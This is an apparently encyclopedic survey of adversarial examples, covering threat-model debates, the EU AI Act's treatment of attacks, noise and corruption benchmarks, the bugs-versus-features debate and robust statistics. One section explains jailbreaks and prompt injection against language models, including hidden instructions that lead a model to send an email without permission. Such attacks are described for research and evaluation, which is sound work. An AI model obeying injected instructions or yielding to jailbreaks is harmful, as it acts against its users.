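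In the short term, they suggest collecting families of changes that people agree are harmless, leaving some families out of training, and testing the model on those. This test covers only some of what an attacker might do. Norm balls avoid the labelling problem because each changed image keeps the label of the clean image, but they cover far fewer inputs.

### The stop sign argument

The first row of the table has no case because Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attacker would have to make a change that no person could detect. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it makes an attack easier to deny and may let it work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different input.

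Research on defences usually restricted the attacker much more. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a random clean input and may change it only within a norm ball. Few of these papers discussed a real threat at any length, so Gilmer and colleagues examined the examples of threats that researchers did give.

The most common example was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why someone who wanted to cause a crash would limit themselves to a slight alteration. Making one takes skill and effort, and it may not work on the car's actual system. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A safe car therefore has to cope with missing or unrecognised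 signs, whether or not its classifier resists small perturbations.

Other examples have similar problems. Researchers suggested that someone might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written. But a bank teller who later compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive. An altered licence plate might fool a traffic camera's software, but people can review the photographs, and a driver who receives a mistaken ticket can challenge it.

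The argument depends on a 2018 search by five researchers, who call their examples "a first, cursory step". They allow that a realistic case might emerge, but a norm ball would still be a poor model of it, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Their argument also applies only to research that claims to improve security, and Goodfellow, one of the five, defends norm balls for basic research.

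### When two identical images differ in status

Under the broad definition, whether an input is adversarial depends on why it was made. If another shopper had taken Goodfellow's photograph of the apple without thinking about vision models, the picture would not have been an adversarial example, even if every pixel had been the same. A program that receives only the pixels therefore cannot always determine whether an input is adversarial.

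The usual reply is that security depends on who chooses the inputs, not on what they look like. The same misclassified picture does far more harm when an attacker keeps resubmitting it, as in the test set attack, than when an ordinary user uploads it now and then. Goodfellow, in a passage of the 2018 paper that gives his own view, says the factors that matter for security include how easily an attacker can find an error, whether many models share it and whether it can be repeated.

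Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the point with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects whether a picture contains a hot dog. On Twitter they found pictures that the app had misclassified, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The granola bar and the cone were ordinary objects, photographed with little staging. The people who posted the pictures presumably had no expertise in machine learning, but Gilmer and colleagues call them attackers because they were trying to make the app fail.

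The same blog post also objects that the definition "begins to fall apart" as it widens. If an adversarial example is just something the system gets wrong, it becomes hard to distinguish a secure system from one that generalises well. This slightly misstates the definition, which requires an attacker but not an error. The objection still has force when the attacker can submit any input, because the defender would then have to remove every error the attacker could find. Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that errors found by an adversary "are still just errors" and are worth removing where possible.

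### The definition in law and technical standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a version of the broad definition. Its *Article 15* sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Paragraph 5, in the European Commission's text, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not mention a small change, a clean original or human perception.

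The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires the system to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. That paragraph lists adversarial examples alongside poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

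The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses different terms from machine-learning researchers. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the Act's "robustness" corresponds to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness. This includes coping with noise and with distribution shift, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look different. Adversarial robustness is closer to what the Act calls "cybersecurity". A misread X-ray would therefore be a matter of robustness if the new machine caused the error, and of cybersecurity if an intruder supplied the image to cause it.

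Nolte and colleagues argue that this division "artificially splits" the concept of cybersecurity, because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional threats. The split could cause confusion, since the AI Act lets some certificates issued under the older law count as evidence that a system meets its cybersecurity requirements. The Commission introduced the separation in its first draft of the AI Act, which moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity. The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds had placed it under "technical robustness".

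They also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research concerns models. This fits the stop sign argument, since a car can be safe even if its sign classifier isn't. Paragraph 5 calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them, and some of those measures can lie outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command.

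These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and without them providers have little detail on what the law's "appropriate" level of protection means in practice. The new regulation also lets systems that meet certain conditions of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

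The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to the vocabulary, which it plans to update every year. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's catalogue entry, the guide covers the stage of a system's life at which an attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues describe their game in largely the same terms. In slides, Vassilev defines adversarial risk as "deliberate actions by motivated adversaries", so intent is central here too.

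### Language models

The broad definition extends easily to language models. A jailbreak is a text input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. It is clearly designed to make the model misbehave, but it does not fit the narrow definition well because it need not be a small change to harmless text. It is difficult to decide what counts as misbehaviour and what the attacker is allowed to do. Rando and colleagues first made this argument in 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

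A language model produces free text for many purposes, so there is no label to check an answer against, and whether the answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but many of these tests count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. Human judges have trouble too, because a non-expert may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

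*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may do it without any attack. A poor score then reflects what the developer chose to build, not how well the model resists an attacker. Goodfellow's definition requires a standard of correct behaviour, and developers do not share one for reproducing copyrighted text.

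The limits on the attacker are also harder to set. Rando and colleagues explain that with images, the correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Norm balls exclude such swaps. But a rule against giving certain dangerous instructions applies whatever the user types, so there is no original text to stay close to. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which in the case of an image classifier would let the attacker simply train it to be wrong.

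Even with no limits on the input, some inputs seem too trivial to count as adversarial examples. If a user asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence the user supplied, the output contains harmful text but shows no new weakness. Rando and colleagues say there is no universal standard for which inputs are valid attacks.

The lack of limits also weakens a common check on experiments. Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, if only by replacing it with a different one. If an attack fails anyway, it is probably flawed. With language models, the automated attacks available in 2025 often failed even without limits, although people working by hand could succeed, so a failed attack was weak evidence that a model was secure.

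Success is easier to define for some attacks on language models. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. If the aim is to make the model send an email without permission, a researcher can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal is often clear in such cases, but researchers still haven't agreed on what the attacker is allowed to do, and testing requires a realistic environment in which the model can act.

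Rando and colleagues also consider the view that these difficulties are a sign of progress, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They consider another view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and never mistake a cat for it. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce, or to test that it never will.

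They propose separating two kinds of research. Showing that someone can make a deployed model cause clear and immediate harm is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. Research aimed at scientific understanding should use smaller problems with exact rules, as work on norm balls did.

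## Adversarial examples as ordinary errors found by searching

Image classifiers often fail on noisy, foggy or oddly composed photographs that people recognize easily. According to the ordinary-error view, adversarial examples are errors of the same kind. Almost every photograph is close to some images that the model gets wrong, and an attacker finds the nearest one by searching. If this is right, adversarial examples need no separate explanation, and models will have them until they stop making mistakes on noisy and unusual images. Researchers including Justin Gilmer, Dan Hendrycks and Nicolas Ford have argued for this view. It extends the remark by Gilmer and colleagues that errors an adversary finds are still just errors.

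This section uses the narrow definition, except for the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A, which can be adversarial examples only under the broad one.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the most precise argument for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start with a clean image that the model gets right and make many noisy copies of it. In each copy, they add a random amount to each of the image's n numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model gets some fraction μ of the copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, σ and μ alone determine the distance from the clean image to the nearest error.

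Let d be the distance from the clean image to the boundary. The shortest way across is at right angles to the boundary, so only the part of the noise that points in this direction can carry a copy over. The rest moves the copy sideways. The part that matters is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model gets a copy wrong when this number is greater than d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives

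d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If the model gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than the distance to the error. Its typical length is σ√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 1/24 the length of random noise that causes one only 1% of the time. The gap comes from the number of dimensions. If an image had only three numbers, the noise would typically have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. Consistent with this, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found in experiments on several kinds of network that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew.

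Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples are scattered densely among other inputs, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Ford and colleagues give a simpler picture, in which the errors can fill one large region whose edge lies close to a correctly classified input. Random noise seldom moves the input across because almost all of the noise is parallel to the edge.

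The formula also gives an idea of how hard it is to push the errors away. At σ = 0.1, it gives these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

The last distance is the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The networks that Ford and colleagues trained had error rates far above what it requires. One trained on images with noise of σ = 0.075 still misclassified 9.6% of test images with the same noise. For about 40% of the test images, another network, trained at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of the image.

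### How well real networks fit the formula

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the σ at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most of the results were close to the line the formula predicts. The results for the adversarially trained network were furthest from that line, with errors further from the test images than predicted.

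The formula fits single images less closely. For one CIFAR-10 picture, it predicted an error at distance 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, it predicted 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189. Each prediction counted only mistakes that gave one particular wrong label, which for the panda was "miniature poodle". When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 from the panda. The formula would predict an error that close only if the model got about 38% of the noisy copies wrong. The formula seems to give the right scale for most images, but an attacker may find a much closer error than it predicts for a particular one.

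Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through the space of images, each containing a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with an attack. In the slices they highlight, both errors lie in the same connected region, which has a nearly straight edge. The error found with an attack differs from the others in the region only in being closer to the clean image. Some other slices look more complicated.

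Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits is a clear exception to this pattern. It resists small changes to every pixel but does worse in noise than an ordinary network. At σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help much against larger ones. A model can therefore become more resistant to small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise, at least on images as simple as black-and-white digits.

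If the attacker starts from a noisy image instead of a clean one, the argument no longer needs a flat boundary, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers errors of any shape. Among all regions that contain a fraction μ of the noisy copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) stays furthest from a typical copy. So for any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With the earlier numbers, a model that gets 99% of the copies right still has an error within 0.23 of at least half of them. The five models that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so their errors could not have been much further from the noisy images unless the models also made fewer errors in noise. There is no such proof for clean images, so the case there depends on the experiments.

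Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none reduced errors on noisy images. They concluded that a quick test on such images would have raised doubts about the defences much earlier, and is far easier than searching for the worst perturbation of every image.

### ImageNet-C: noise, fog and blur

The view also needs evidence that models often fail when nobody is attacking them. To test this, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, including low-light noise, blur from camera motion, snow, frost, fog, and JPEG compression artifacts. The corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, and the score is an average over all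 of them, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst change for a particular model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by adding up its error rates over the five severities of each corruption, dividing by AlexNet's total for that corruption, and averaging the resulting percentages over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet, a network from 2012, therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, scored 76.7. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so progress on clean images had carried over only partly to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each model loses when the corruptions are added, and found almost no progress since AlexNet on this measure.

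Ford and colleagues found a more striking failure by accident. A network they had trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of the images with the most severe noise. When they tested it on the public copies of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as compressed JPEG files, its accuracy on that noise fell to 10%. It classified one picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified the compressed version as a submarine. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. No attacker had chosen the change, but it caused the kind of error that researchers associate with adversarial examples.

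Newer models do better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an average failure rate on ImageNet-C of 39.3% for ResNet-50 and 21.3% for a large vision transformer, which still failed on 41.3% of images at the highest severity. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model, by 9.4%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 types of corruption and extends the ImageNet-C score to models that answer questions about pictures. On one of its two tests, the best model still made 62.9% as many errors as the weakest.

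These scores have become harder to interpret because current models train on huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that these collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a good score may only mean that the model has seen similar images before. They designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The models' scores varied widely, but the best models matched or beat the best people.

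This result is a problem for the ordinary-error view. If the best models handle strange distortions as well as people do, poor performance on distorted images cannot by itself explain why tiny changes fool models but not people. Supporters can answer that matching people on average is not enough, because the most severe distortions in LAION-C are nearly impossible for both people and models, and the formula requires error rates far below what such a test can measure.

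### ImageNet-A: photographs that models get wrong

A search can also find errors among photographs that nobody has altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in the ImageNet-A dataset. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a person would rarely confuse and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks recognised. They then limited how often each confusion could appear, to keep the mistakes varied, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. Both networks failed on 8,925 of these, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 went into the dataset.

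Hendrycks and colleagues call these photographs adversarial examples because they fit OpenAI's broad definition. The photographers weren't trying to fool a model, but the researchers chose the photographs because they fooled one.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. This score is a poor measure of how often ResNet-50 fails in normal use, because the dataset contains only pictures that networks of its kind got wrong. But DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the pictures, also scored only about 2%, so different networks evidently share many of the same weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

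Many of the mistakes come from relying on the background or on a single striking detail. Networks associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A network classified different frames of a video of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Slight changes in the picture changed the wrong answer, much as they might in an attack.

Larger networks and new designs soon raised the scores, and the vision transformer DeiT-base reached 28.2% in the same paper. But a better score on natural photographs gives little protection against small perturbations. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), a CLIP model classified 30.3% of ImageNet-A correctly, well above the earliest scores, but 0.0% after a gradient attack. The attack reduced its accuracy on standard ImageNet images from 62.1% to 1.1%. Adversarial training helps but does not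 remove the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an adversarially trained ImageNet model whose accuracy falls from 75.0% to 53.6% under attack at the standard budget of 4/255.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

The formula explains why an error in noise implies a nearby error, but not why the boundary is where it is. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern in the images that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are faint, so an attacker can reverse them with a small change.

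They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The features that matter here are useful but not robust. For example, suppose a faint texture measures about +0.01 in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs. It could identify the animal very reliably in clean photographs, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can make any cat measure like a dog, even though the same attacker could do little to change the shape of the ears.

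To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment with CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They gave each training image a new target label. In one version, the target was random. In the other, it depended on the true class, so that every dog might become "frog".
3. They changed each image slightly until the classifier gave the target label. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog.
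4. They trained a new network from scratch on the changed images, with the target labels as if they were correct.
5. They tested the new network on clean images with their true labels.

Nearly all of the new training labels look wrong to a person, but the new network got 63.3% of clean test images right with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

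The version with fixed targets is more convincing. All of its dogs are labelled "frog", so a network that learned what dogs look like would call a clean dog a frog. A network that correctly answers "dog" must have learned something from images that showed another animal but that the attack had pushed towards "dog". With random targets, the attack may make an image look very slightly more like its target, and a network can learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues designed the fixed version partly to rule this out.

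The explanation also accounts for the way adversarial examples transfer between networks. If several networks learn the same faint patterns, a change that reverses those patterns should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

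In another experiment, they built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data. But the effect is limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the new network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

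Later theory gives some support to the idea that ordinary training favours fragile features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves this for simplified data in which robust features are sparse and fragile ones are dense. On such data, a network learns mainly the fragile features under ordinary training, and adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

### The debate over bugs and features

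In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. Hendrycks and Gilmer argued that the finding was a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted: models learn superficial patterns that hold in the training data, and they fail when those patterns change. Fog or a new camera can change the patterns by accident, while an attacker chooses the most harmful change available. Hendrycks and Gilmer pointed to models that can classify pictures from fine detail alone, even though the pictures look blank grey to a person. They wanted researchers to test models on many more kinds of change, because training against small perturbations can make a model less accurate on foggy images.

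In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that small perturbations are only a tiny part of what models should withstand, and they saw the models that use fine detail as further evidence for their account. But they disagreed about how most researchers had understood failures in noise. In their view, researchers had usually seen these failures as defects that better models would not have. Features that are useful for test accuracy are not defects by that measure, and a model could become more accurate on clean images by relying more heavily on fragile ones.

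The two positions are compatible. Fragile features may be one reason models make errors in noise, and the formula then explains why those errors are so close to clean images. But the two positions suggest different remedies. If adversarial examples are only leftover mistakes, they should disappear as models improve, but if they result from models using the data well, someone has to specify which features the model may not use.

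Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for perturbations found by ordinary projected gradient descent.

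He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave the true label on only 2.5% of clean images and the shifted label on 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible animals to call dogs "frogs". With ordinary attacks, the network also gave the shifted label more often than the true one, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran measured perturbations by the ℓ2 norm, the true label was more common, by 33.2% to 27.3%. How strongly a network relies on the fragile features therefore depends on the details of the attack.

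Nakkiran also built a problem in which overfitting makes a network vulnerable even though the data seem to contain no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a network until it fitted almost all of 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on nearly every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

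Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing the bugs would therefore not be enough. They also thought Nakkiran's perturbations strengthened the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features, because a new network trained on the perturbations that did not transfer learned nothing about clean images.

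Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common each kind is. They compare how a group of separately trained networks responds to an image before and after an attack. If the group's answer barely changes, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one network. They call this an adversarial bug. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while larger budgets mostly produced changes to useful features. The bugs were also fragile. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images with perturbations like Nakkiran's, the network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. With images from an ordinary attack at the same budget, it kept the wrong answer about 95% of the time. They think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

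Neither side's explanation has become standard, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025), who suggest another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their effects add up. On this account, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues worked because the perturbations contained mixtures of patterns that the network uses. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of overlap, and found signs of it.

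## How adversarial inputs differ from outliers and unexpected inputs

Statisticians have studied robustness since the 1960s, and they usually call an estimate robust if a few bad data points can't ruin it. Adversarial robustness instead means giving the right answer to an input under every change that the threat model allows. This section uses the broad definition to compare malicious inputs with other unusual data, and the narrow one to ask whether a program can detect them.

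### Contamination and the breakdown point

The five measurements 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean of 10. Their median, the middle value when they are in order, is also 10. If someone mistypes the 11 as 1,000, the mean rises to about 208 but the median is still 10. A larger error would move the mean further, without limit.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary has to change to push the estimate arbitrarily far. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the breakdown point of the mean of n values is 1/n, because changing one value is enough. With the five measurements above, changing any two leaves the median between 9 and 11, so an adversary has to change three. For large datasets, the breakdown point of the median is about one half.

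Statisticians describe bad data with contamination models, which limit how many points an adversary may corrupt but not how far away the corrupted points may lie. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each data point comes from the intended distribution P with probability 1 − η and from some other distribution H with probability η. The data therefore follow the mixture

(1 − η)P + ηH

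The adversary chooses the distribution H without seeing the data, and can add bad points but not remove good ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) focuses on a stronger adversary, who inspects n clean data points and then replaces any ηn of them with arbitrary values.

An adversary who can remove points as well as add them can distort an estimate more. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and η is 10%. An adversary who only adds enormous values moves the median by about 0.14. An adversary who replaces the lowest tenth of the data with enormous values moves it by about 0.25. According to Kamath, researchers are still working out how much difference each of the stronger adversary's powers makes.

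Collecting more data does not remove this error. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that an adversary can contaminate two normal distributions with slightly different means so that both produce the same mixture. Nobody could then tell from the data which mean was correct.

Corrupted points are harder to find when the data have many dimensions. Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical clean point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. An adversary replaces 1% of the points with points that also lie 100 from the centre, but all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 1. Diakonikolas and Kane think the main difficulty of the subject is that nobody can pick out the corrupted points one at a time, even when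 they move the mean a lot.

The corrupted points can be detected as a group because they raise the variance of the data from 1 to about 100 in the direction where they lie. Kamath explains that for well-behaved data such as these, if no direction has unusually large variance, the mean of the data must be close to the true mean. Algorithms developed since 2016 can therefore look for a direction with too much variance, remove points that lie far out along it, and repeat. Every earlier method had either a running time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions or an error that grew with that number.

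### A few large changes and many small ones

Suppose that, instead of mistyping one measurement, someone adds 0.5 to all five. The mean and the median both rise from 10 to 10.5, so the median has no advantage. No other estimator would do better without outside information, because the new numbers look exactly like clean measurements of something whose true value is 10.5. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) make the general point that if an adversary can only move the data slightly, the corrupted data are already about as good an estimate of the original distribution as anyone can get.

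A few points changed without limit and every point changed slightly are therefore different threats, and statisticians measure them with different distances. Total variation distance limits how often a data point changes, as *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) explains, while Wasserstein distance limits how far points move on average. Another version of Wasserstein distance, written W∞, limits the largest move of any point. For the five measurements, the distances are:

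| Change | Total variation | Average move | Largest move (W∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 becomes 1,000 | 0.2 | 197.8 | 989 |
| Every value rises by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so adding 0.5 to everything is the worst possible change by that measure. By either of the other measures, it is tiny compared with the typing error. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) notes that total variation can be tiny when Wasserstein distance is infinite, and that Wasserstein distance can be tiny when total variation is 1. A guarantee stated in one distance may therefore give no protection against a change that is small in the other. For example, a method that tolerates 5% bad images may not help if a hospital's new scanner makes every image slightly brighter.

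Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses these distances to train models that can withstand a change in the data. Instead of the average loss over the training data, it minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within some distance r of that data:

min over θ of [ max over Q within r of P of the average of L(θ, x, y) over Q ]

Here P is the distribution of the training data, and Q is a distribution the model might meet in use. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) notes that most defences against adversarial examples deal with changes to individual data points instead of a change from P to Q.

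Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is equivalent to adversarial training for one choice of distance. If r limits the largest move of any image and the labels stay fixed, the worst-case distribution Q moves each training image to the worst point in its norm ball, as adversarial training does. If r limits the average move, the adversary can leave most images alone and move a few much farther. If r limits total variation, the adversary can replace a fraction r of the examples with anything. DRO can therefore describe both adversarial inputs and outliers, but a model trained with the distance for one has no guarantee against the other.

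Robust statistics and DRO also differ in when the data change. Blanchet and colleagues explain that contamination happens before the statistician chooses an estimate, whereas the shifts that DRO guards against happen after someone has chosen a model. The statistician can examine the contaminated data and try to work out what the clean data were. Someone who deploys a model has to prepare for shifts that haven't happened yet, like the defender who commits first in the game that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

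Because of this difference, methods can treat the same example in opposite ways. Suppose a training photograph of a dog is mislabelled "ship", so its loss is high. A method that is robust to outliers would give it little weight, because points that fit badly are often errors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes a form of DRO that instead drops the examples with the lowest loss and trains on the rest. This protects the model if hard examples become more common, but gives the mislabelled photograph more influence.

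Some newer methods handle both threats at once. The 2025 paper allows an adversary to corrupt part of the training data and also allows the distribution to shift when the model is in use. Nietert and colleagues let an adversary replace a fraction η of the data arbitrarily and move the rest by ρ on average. If the data's variance is not too large in any direction, their method estimates the mean with an error of order √η + ρ, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the amount of data grows. They found that handling either threat alone was fairly straightforward, but handling both together required a new algorithm.

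The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is another way to combine the threats. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes it in two steps: every point can move within a fixed radius, and a limited fraction of points can move anywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it to models that answer with a set of labels, chosen to include the right label with, say, 90% probability. Such a model includes every label whose error score is below a threshold, which its designers set using clean data. If 2% of inputs might change without limit, the designers must start with the threshold that would give 92% on clean data, then raise it by as much as a small move could change the score.

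Anyone using DRO must choose which distance to use and how large r should be. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that a small r may leave out the shift that actually happens, while a large one makes the model too cautious. Their bound on the model's error after a shift has one term that falls as r grows and another that rises. They find that DRO works best when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. This fits the usual experiments on adversarial examples, which limit the size of the perturbation in advance, better than it fits real attackers, who can choose the size too.

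### Comparing outliers, unexpected inputs and malicious inputs

An outlier is a data point far from the bulk of the data, whatever the cause. An unexpected input is unusual but not intended to cause an error, such as a photograph taken in fog. A malicious input comes from someone who wants the model to make a mistake.

| | Outliers | Unexpected inputs | Malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Often nobody; they may be typing errors or rare cases | Nobody who wants an error | An attacker |
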